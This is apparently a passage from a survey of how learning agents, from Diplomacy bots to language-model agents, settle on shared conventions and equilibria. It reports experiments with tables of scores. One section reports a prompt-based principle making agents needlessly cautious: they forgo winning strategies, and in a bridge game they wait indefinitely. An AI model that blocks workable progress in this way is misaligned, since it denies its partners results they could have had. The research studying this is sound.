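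### Seven players and no messages

The board is a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and wins by controlling 18 centres. On every turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. In the no-press version, players can't exchange messages, so they can signal only through their orders.

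If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule divides one point among the players in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average about 14.3% each.

Taking a defended province requires support, and a support order works only if it matches the attack. Suppose two players want to take a province from a third, and each has one unit next to it. They succeed if one attacks and the other supports that attack, but they fail if both attack or both support. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that either of the successful arrangements can be a stable equilibrium. A player who follows one arrangement among players who follow the other will do badly.

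*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem in a much smaller game. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, they get nothing. Otherwise, the two players in the majority get 1/2 each and the third loses 1. "Everyone chooses 0" and "everyone chooses 1" are both equilibria, but a player who has learned to choose 0 loses 1 in every round against two opponents who choose 1. An equilibrium policy can therefore fail to secure an equal share, which is the total payoff divided by the number of players. The equal share is 0 in this game and 14.3% in Diplomacy. In a two-player zero-sum game with identical roles, any equilibrium policy secures an equal share.

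### Training without human games

Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA in self-play, starting from random neural networks. A player in Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, far too many to compare. DORA therefore handles each turn in four steps:

1. One network proposes promising orders for every player.
2. Another network estimates the value of the positions that could result. This turns the current turn into a one-round game, and DORA computes an approximate equilibrium of it.
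3. DORA tries small changes to the proposed orders. If a change would do better against the equilibrium, it adds the new orders and computes the equilibrium again.
4. The agents play the equilibrium orders, and both networks learn from the result.

In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against five leading players, including the one ranked first on a major Diplomacy website. The players could practise against DORA as often as they liked beforehand. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. An agent trained only to exploit DORA could still beat it, winning between 86% and 91% of games, depending on DORA's settings.

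For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. DipNet, an earlier agent, imitates human games, and SearchBot adds one turn of planning to imitation.

| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
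| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |

Against DipNet, DORA got more than an equal share, but less than half of what SearchBot got. Against SearchBot, it got less than an equal share. General weakness can't explain this, because SearchBot scored almost nothing when it played alone against six DORAs. The clearest evidence of incompatible equilibria comes from two DORA runs with different seeds. Agents trained by the same method should be about equally strong, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

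Starting from human play helped, but the benefit faded with more training. Bakhtin and colleagues started another agent from networks trained on human games, and kept using the original human-trained network to propose orders during training. The agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. When the network that proposed orders also learned from self-play, the score after 300,000 updates was 18.6%. Continued self-play thus moved the agents away from conventions that worked with human-like players.

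### A penalty for leaving human-like play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, countered this drift by including human-likeness in the objective. Their method, piKL, needs a policy τ that imitates human players, called the anchor. Player i then maximises

u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where u is the player's expected payoff, πᵢ is its policy and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one policy is from another:

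D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)], summed over all actions a.

D is 0 if the agent plays exactly like the anchor, and it grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely choose. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. If the others' behaviour is fixed and action a has an expected payoff of Q(a), the best policy chooses a with probability proportional to

τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ).

For example, suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, but the alternative would raise the player's score by 0.05. The agent chooses the alternative about 15% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.01. With a small λ, the agent can therefore correct human mistakes that would substantially lower its score, while still following human habits where the options are about equally good.

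The weight can also decide which equilibria exist. In the driving game, with its payoffs of 1 and 0, suppose that people keep right 90% of the time and that both agents use the same λ. If p is each agent's probability of keeping right, training comes to rest where

p/(1 − p) = 9e^((2p − 1)/λ).

With λ = 0.1, "both keep left" is still stable, so agents that start there stay there despite the penalty. That equilibrium disappears once λ rises above about 0.18. With λ = 0.2, the only remaining equilibrium has both agents following the human convention of keeping right about 99.9% of the time, more reliably than people do.

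Jacob and colleagues used piKL to plan each turn in Diplomacy, without further training. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as that policy when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it was both stronger and better at predicting human orders than the same planning method without a penalty. DORA's most likely orders matched those of human players only 29.1% of the time. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, whose Hanabi results appear above, also keeps a fixed human anchor throughout training to prevent drift away from human play.

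### The 2022 tournament

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then built the penalty into self-play training. When their agent, Diplodocus, plans, it draws each player's λ from a range between 0.0001 and 0.1 to represent players who follow human habits more or less closely. It then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn. Diplodocus thus models the other players as human-like but is nearly free to choose the strongest reply.

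The researchers entered four agents in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people. The players knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. To discourage collusion, the organisers paid people by the hour instead of by result. Two versions of Diplodocus took part, trained with different ranges of λ. The other agents were DORA and BRBot, which had learned the best response to the imitation policy. The rank in the last column uses Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of opponents and the country played, and covers the 43 participants with at least five games:

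| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The agents' scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is unlikely to be due to chance, but the results don't show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. The contractor that ran the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

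Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. One wrote that DORA did not seem to "account for vindictiveness", because it kept expecting a neighbour not to attack. Another said DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, although they disagreed about which version.

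In a separate test with other agents, an agent that started from human play and then trained without a penalty scored 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%. The two versions of Diplodocus, which trained with the penalty, scored 28% and 29%. The test somewhat favoured Diplodocus, because five of the eight agents in the pool planned the same way it did.

Meta's later agent Cicero also negotiates in ordinary language. Cicero first predicts each player's orders from the conversation, then uses piKL to find better orders that stay close to those predictions (Meta, 2022). It played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

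### Adding a few observations to self-play

An earlier method needs far less human data. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, considered an agent that will join a group with an established convention and has seen a small sample of the group's behaviour. The agents train together in self-play, but each also gets credit for matching the sample. Agent i maximises

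expected payoff + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s),

where the sum covers every observed pair of a situation s and the action a that a member of the group took in it.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that such a sample can enlarge the convention's basin of attraction. The proof concerns a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other. Before learning starts, the trainer overwrites part of the random starting policy so that it matches the sample. The main condition is that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best response never moves further away from it. The argument then has two parts:

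- If a starting policy already leads to the convention, moving it closer cannot take it out of the basin. The sample therefore never does harm.
- Take a starting policy that leads elsewhere, and change it to match the convention one situation at a time. At the end it is the convention itself, so at some step it must enter the basin. If the sample includes the situation changed at that step, it can bring in a policy that would otherwise have stayed out.

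For example, suppose two drivers meet at five junctions, and changing sides between junctions carries a large penalty. The best response is to stay on whichever side the other driver uses at three or more junctions. If the initial policy keeps right at only two junctions, both drivers end up on the left. Adding one observation of someone keeping right at a third junction makes both end up on the right.

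In the main experiment, ten agents moved around a grid to reach their goals, gaining 1 for each goal and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Across 20 self-play runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent from one kind of group did badly when it joined nine agents from the other. Twenty observed actions, two for each agent, were enough for new agents to learn the group's convention when combined with self-play. Agents that only imitated those 20 actions did not learn to drive competently. The observed actions only have to indicate which convention the group uses, since agents can learn the rest through self-play.

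The extra term can also create new equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If the data force one agent always to choose A, the other four can settle on B, a split that would not be stable without the extra term. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest reducing λ to zero during training, although a constant λ worked in their experiments. piKL instead keeps its penalty, so its agents settle at an equilibrium of a slightly different game.

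### When starting near the opponents is not enough

Ge and colleagues tested whether human-like starting points and penalties reliably secure an equal share. In the majority game, they fixed two opponents that chose 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51. Always choosing 1 earns about 0.01 per round against them, and always choosing 0 loses about 0.01. The learner knew the opponents' policy exactly and could use it as its starting point or anchor. Over 100 runs for each method, the learners ended as follows:

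| Training method | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from scratch | 52% | 48% |
| Self-play starting from the opponents' policy | 48% | 52% |
| The same with a penalty, λ = 0.01 | 42% | 58% |
| Training directly against the opponents | 0% | 100% |

The opponents' policy lies almost on the boundary between the two basins, so random variation in the sampled games determines which equilibrium self-play reaches. A penalty with λ = 0.01 is too weak to prevent this.

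In the other game, self-play failed every time. Thirty players each choose A, B or C. If more than a fifth choose A, then B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats B and B beats A. The opponents chose A about 40% of the time and B about 60%, so B was the best reply. A learner in self-play moves towards B at first, but all its copies move with it. Once a fifth or fewer of them choose A, C becomes the best choice and they all switch to it. The real opponents still chose A often enough to make C the worst choice, so this policy lost an average of 12.67 per round against them, while B earned 1.

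Ge and colleagues designed both games to expose such failures, so the games don't show how often human-regularised training fails in practice. A much larger λ would also have earned an equal share, because a player who exactly copies identical opponents gets the same average payoff as they do. But real imitation policies are imperfect, and in Diplomacy they play worse than the people they imitate.

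Training directly against the opponents avoids both failures if the learner knows their policy and they don't change it quickly. BRBot used this approach in Diplomacy, but its model of people made more blunders than people do. The theory also requires all opponents to use the same policy. A large pool of players approximately meets this requirement, because facing six random members is almost the same as facing six copies of the pool's average policy. For a seven-player game with 10,000 people in the pool, the difference in payoff is at most 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1.

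### What human data costs

The amount of human data needed can be small. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars in self-play with a penalty for departing from an imitation policy, then tested them among recordings of real traffic. With 30 minutes of human driving data, the share of test drives in which the car caused a collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for a leading imitation method trained on 52 days of data. However, the share of drives in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the car, so the test doesn't show how well it would coordinate with people who adapt.

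A more lasting drawback is that the agent can inherit inefficient conventions from the data. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes David Silver's account of how the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned. In self-play it rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had developed over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study. A strong penalty for unusual moves could have prevented these discoveries. A better move in Go works even if the opponent has never seen it, but a better way to arrange an attack in Diplomacy is useless until an ally understands it. An agent that maximizes only its own score therefore has reason to keep the old way.

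The sample can even determine whether agents reach the better of two equilibria. In a stag hunt on a grid, Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents never learned to hunt the stag together through ordinary training, but they often did when they also saw a moderate sample of stag hunters' behaviour. A sample from a group that only gathered plants would have encouraged them to learn the worse equilibrium.

Human data can preserve unfair conventions in the same way. If a couple in the battle of the sexes always goes to the opera by custom, the partner who prefers football gets 1 instead of 2, but would get nothing by going to football alone. An agent trained to fit in will learn to accept this. It may also follow the custom more strictly than people do, as in the driving example, where a 90% habit became 99.9%. As such agents join a population, the deviations that could start a different custom become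 rarer. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) reports a related effect among agents trained with deep reinforcement learning.

A developer could instead supply examples of a convention that people don't yet follow. Lerer and Peysakhovich took their examples of stag hunting from artificial agents trained with altered payoffs that made hunting easier to learn. But an agent trained on such examples would do well only if enough of its partners adopted the convention too.

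## Language-model agents: conventions from text and from group interaction

The Diplomacy agents learned human conventions from recorded games. A language model starts with many conventions from its training text, and with a tendency to treat some as more natural than others. In most of the experiments below, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. The model receives the rules and the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, and the outcome depends on how it responds to them.

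### Two readings of one light

In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models can coordinate with strangers in a version of the cat and dog game described earlier. As before, Alice can signal to Bob with a light without losing points, let him see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. In this version, letting him see the animal means removing a wall and losing 5 points instead of 3, and the pair get 0.5 points instead of 1 if Bob declines to guess. A right guess still gains them 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10.

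Alice can signal with the light, which earns 10 if both players read it the same way, or remove the wall, which guarantees 5. Suppose she believes Bob will always guess and will read her signal correctly with probability q. Signalling is then worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, which exceeds 5 only if q is above 3/4. Between strangers q is about 1/2, so signalling is worth about 0.

The prompts told the models that their partners were independent and asked them to aim for high scores with such partners. Many used the light anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but chose "on" for cat because turning on the light is an action and cat is the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "the natural convention" was "on" for dog, so the pair failed.

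Gemini used the same code consistently, so two copies of it could coordinate. Other models did not use one code consistently. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it had seen.

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs that play both roles. This allows a direct comparison of self-play and cross-play:

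| Programs playing together | Average score |
|---|---|
| One program in both roles | 9.75 |
| Two programs written separately by the same model | 2.41 |
| Programs written by different models | −0.51 |

Programs that simply removed the wall would have scored 5 in every row. The results behind the middle figure varied widely between models. Gemini's programs always scored 10 together, while those of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5. Each of these two results comes from only three pairs of programs.

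### More capable models and more reasoning

A model that reasons for longer might be expected to notice that no shared code exists. Hayler and colleagues measured how often three newer models removed the wall when playing Alice at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

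More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 greatly and GPT-5.6 Sol very little. It lowered the average score of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to assume a convention that their partner did not share.

General capability did not predict a model's choice either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always removed it, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Many models identified the safe option but rejected it because of its certain cost of 5, and then justified relying on an arbitrary code.

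### Words and alphabetical order as focal points

A focal point is an option that stands out to everyone, so strangers may choose it without agreeing to beforehand. Other-play is designed to ignore labels that the rules treat alike, but a language model reads those labels as words, so changing them can change its behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. The GPT models removed the wall more often when Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, and Qwen3-14B ended the game more often when they translated it into German.

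The programs often matched signals to animals by putting both in order, but they didn't all use the same order. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so a lit bulb meant cat. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so a dark bulb meant cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

A modified version of Tiny Hanabi, a small card game, shows how the alphabetical order of labels can help agents coordinate. Each player holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees this choice before replying. The first player can signal card 1 with A and card 2 with C, or the reverse. Either code always earns 10 if both players follow it, while choosing B earns a safe 8. Nearly all the programs used the alphabetical code, A for 1 and C for 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53 when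 paired. A method that ignores labels could not distinguish the two codes, so it would choose B and earn 8.

In the original version, only the reverse code always earns 10. The alphabetical code earns nothing when the first player holds card 2 and the second holds card 1. Some programs used the reverse code and others used the alphabetical one, so programs by different models averaged only 6.48 together, compared with 9.48 in self-play. Methods that ignore labels do well in this version because the payoffs alone determine the solution.

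A similar conflict arose in a game where one lever had a payoff of 1.01 and another had a lower payoff but was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff.

Reading the rules can also help models find a better equilibrium that ordinary learning misses. In another game, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline. Alice, standing above, can see which, but Bob sees only whether she jumps. They gain a small reward if she jumps and he releases a trampoline. It is an equilibrium for Alice never to jump and Bob never to pull the lever, and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms usually converge to this outcome and stay there. Several language models instead reasoned that Alice would jump only if she had seen a trampoline, so Bob should pull the lever when she jumps.

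### Written principles for strangers

Treutlein and colleagues wanted designers to share high-level ideas without sharing code or random seeds. Hayler and colleagues propose a way to do this with language models, in which every developer adds a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, to their agent's instructions. The handwritten version tells the agent to avoid actions that rely on a signalling code if an equivalent code could replace it, and actions that rely on an arbitrary division of roles between similar players.

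With this definition in their prompts, models that chose their actions turn by turn always removed the wall in Cat and Dog. In a later test of every pairing of four models, each pairing scored exactly 5 in every game it played. Giving the models examples of good coordination from three other games was much less reliable. For programs written by different models, the definition raised the average score in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46 but had little effect in most other games.

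The definition can also make agents too cautious. Hayler and colleagues tested a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, with symbols as signals and coloured levers in place of the animals. The players can create a code as they go. If Bob guesses at random in the first round and both then keep to the code that the result reveals, they average 0 in that round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Always revealing the answer earns 50. The average scores for pairs of copies were:

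| Model | Without the definition | With the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 |

The definition eliminated the games that went badly, which had made up 4% of Grok's games and 16% of GPT-5.2's, but it also cut Grok's average score nearly in half. In another game, where a bridge collapses if both players stay on it for too long, agents following the definition sometimes waited indefinitely for each other to cross first. Hayler and colleagues note that off-belief learning would be similarly cautious in the ten-round game, because it treats a partner's past signals as random.

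An automatic search for a better text started from five candidates. In each of 20 steps, GPT-5.4 proposed a change to one candidate, and a critic revised programs that Grok 4.1 Fast had already written for Cat and Dog and the bridge game to follow the new text. Each candidate was judged by how well separately written programs scored together in each game. The search kept a new candidate only if no other candidate was at least as good in both games and better in one.

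The search found a text about two thirds shorter than the handwritten one. It instructs agents to prefer actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Across the games tested, Grok did better with this text than with the handwritten version when it acted turn by turn, although the search had used only programs. Gains were modest for programs by different models, and neither text improved scores in a small version of Hanabi.

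Developers must agree on both texts in advance. If Alice uses the light but Bob follows the definition, he declines to guess and they score 0.5, which is better than a wrong guess but far below the 5 they could have scored.

### Conventions that form in a group

A group can also develop a convention without any written principle. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In the main experiment, the software repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. Each agent saw its last five interactions in its prompt but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

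All the agents in a group ran on the same model, one of three Llama models from Meta or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, groups came to agree on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested groups of language-model agents with just two letters, Q and M. The letters were equally good, but the groups didn't choose them equally often. When they had no memory, agents running on Llama 3 chose M in 2,435 of 5,000 trials, slightly less than half. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. So did every group running on Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 groups running on Llama 2. With Claude, 26 of 40 groups settled on M, a majority that could be due to chance.

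The bias came from how agents responded to their experience. Agents running on Llama 3.1 nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. After two mismatches, however, their response depended on the letters:

| First round: own letter, partner's letter | Second round: own letter, partner's letter | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| M, Q | Q, M | M in 85% of cases |
| Q, M | M, Q | Q in 45% of cases |

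The two histories are mirror images, so an agent that treated the letters alike would return to its original letter equally often in both. By the third interaction, agents chose M about 56% of the time overall. This made M more likely to succeed, and agents repeated it after each success, which spread it through the group. Testing a single agent at the start would not have revealed this bias. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training showed a similar effect with two random strings as names, so instruction training cannot be the only cause.

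### How many agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues next tested how hard it was to replace an established convention. They started each group with every agent remembering only one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. The number of committed agents needed to convert the group was:

| Model | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
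| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The required share of committed agents ranged from zero to 67%, compared with about 25% in an earlier experiment with people. The groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents. "Everyone chooses Q" is a Nash equilibrium of the game, but it is not stable under the way this model responds to its memory, so the group moves to M.

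The thresholds are rough and depend on the setup. The Llama 3 tests used larger groups, agents that remembered only three interactions, and three runs per test instead of ten. For the other models, the committed agents had to succeed within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time. Still, the results suggest that someone who controls a few agents could change a whole group's convention, and that the number needed depends on the model and the convention. Each group used only one model, and different models' preferences might conflict in a mixed group.

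### Do these groups behave socially?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object to treating these results as evidence of spontaneous social behaviour. They point out that the simulation's code narrows an agent's list of names to the last one that matched, which makes later matches more likely. They also argue that the models may be reproducing training text about such games. When they showed 14 models the game's rules, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Many, though fewer, predicted that play would converge on one choice.

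Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the narrowing rule is a standard part of the naming game. A rule that helps two agents agree does not explain how a whole group agrees, because different pairs may first settle on different names. If every pair kept the first name it agreed on, the group could never reach a single convention.

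They also asked the models whether they were playing against one partner or a population. The models always answered that they had one partner, so they were not deliberately reproducing the group result. Knowing that coordination games converge would also not show a model which letter to favour, or lead a group to abandon a letter everyone already agreed on.

The reply is persuasive about the collective bias and the tipping points, which Barrie and Törnberg hardly discuss. Their criticism still counts against using these groups as stand-ins for human societies, since a model that has read about conventions may imitate them without the causes that produce them in humans. For someone deploying such agents, whether the behaviour occurs matters more than where it comes from. But all the names in the experiments were equally good, so the results don't show whether a group would find a better convention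 or get stuck with a worse one.

### Lessons that discourage cooperation

Agents can also carry text from one game into another. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, October 2025) tested whether a curriculum, a sequence of training games, would teach agents to cooperate. The final task was a ten-round public goods game. In each round, four agents running on different models received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token an agent put in returned 0.4 tokens to that agent and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Agents could then spend 1 token to take 3 away from another agent.

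Before this task, some groups played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version and a short public goods game without punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the software added to the agents' later prompts. One such lesson, from a three-round game, recommended defecting from the first round. The average payoffs in the final task were:

| Preparation | Average payoff |
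|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| The same games in random order | 182.0 |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 |
| Full curriculum with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum lowered payoffs by 27.4% compared with no preparation, and contributions also fell faster. Agents that never contributed or punished would have ended with 200 tokens each, and contributions can only raise the group's total. An average of 153.6 therefore means punishment destroyed at least 46 tokens per agent.

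The last row shows that the written lessons lowered the agents' earnings. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced them with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents that had played the same games earned more than those with no preparation. Pessimism based on earlier games appeared in 62% of the reasoning records with the strategic lessons and in fewer than 5% with the neutral advice.

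In theory, purely selfish agents would defect in the final task too, because they know when it ends. Agents without lessons contributed anyway, while the lessons led other agents to expect the betrayal that would justify defecting. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test a curriculum that began with cooperative games, or lessons written by people. They changed only the prompts, whereas Piche and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a model's weights can lead to defection.

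Letting each agent send a single word worked much better in a four-player stag hunt. Each agent earned 10 if all four hunted stag, but if anyone hunted hare, the stag hunters got nothing and the hare hunters got 3. If each of the other three hunts stag with probability q, stag is the better choice only when 10q³ > 3, or q is above about 67%. Groups of four different models never cooperated without messages. When each agent could first send one word, usually "stag", cooperation rose to 96.7%.

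Messages were less useful when agents had a reason to break their word. In the public goods game, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the pot was multiplied by 4 instead of 1.6, agents with messages contributed everything. But agents then got back a full token for each one they contributed, so contributing no longer reduced their own payoff.

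### Selecting one equilibrium for a team

A developer who controls every agent can build equilibrium selection into the training. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a method for doing this with teams of language models that solve problems together. One agent may expect the team to divide up a task while another expects a debate, and small changes in a prompt can switch the team between the two. If learning keeps returning, with probability at least p, to a convention that is worse by Δ, the total expected loss grows by at least pΔ with every update.

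In DICE, each agent uses the smooth choice rule that Leonardos and Piliouras studied, in which an action's probability is proportional to e^(expected payoff/α). The temperature α corresponds to the exploration rate in their work and can differ between agents and situations. Xie and colleagues prove that only one equilibrium of this kind exists if the lowest temperature exceeds a coupling constant, which measures how strongly the agents' policies affect one another's incentives. Under further conditions, each training step reduces the team's distance from that equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion.

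This method can select the better of two unequal conventions, with some loss of reliability, but it can't usefully choose between two equal ones. In the driving game with its original payoffs of 1 and 0, the coupling constant is 1/2. Any temperature above that leaves a single equilibrium, in which both drivers choose sides at random and crash half the time. If matching on the right were worth 2, the constant would be 3/4. At a temperature of 0.8, each driver would then keep right about 89% of the time, but the two would still fail to match in about a fifth of their meetings.

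Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for large language models, and use it mainly as a design guide. They offer two versions of their method. DICE-PC leaves the models unchanged and learns which settings each should use, such as how randomly it writes and whether it may use tools. DICE-FT changes the models' weights and limits how far each update can move them. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the two versions scored on average 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points higher, respectively, than comparable methods.

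Those gains alone don't show that a unique equilibrium caused them, because DICE also adds a coordinator and learned estimates of each action's value. Both versions depend on shared training and a coordinator that combines the agents' answers, so they suit a team with one developer. The strangers in Cat and Dog would still need a principle that their developers had agreed on separately.
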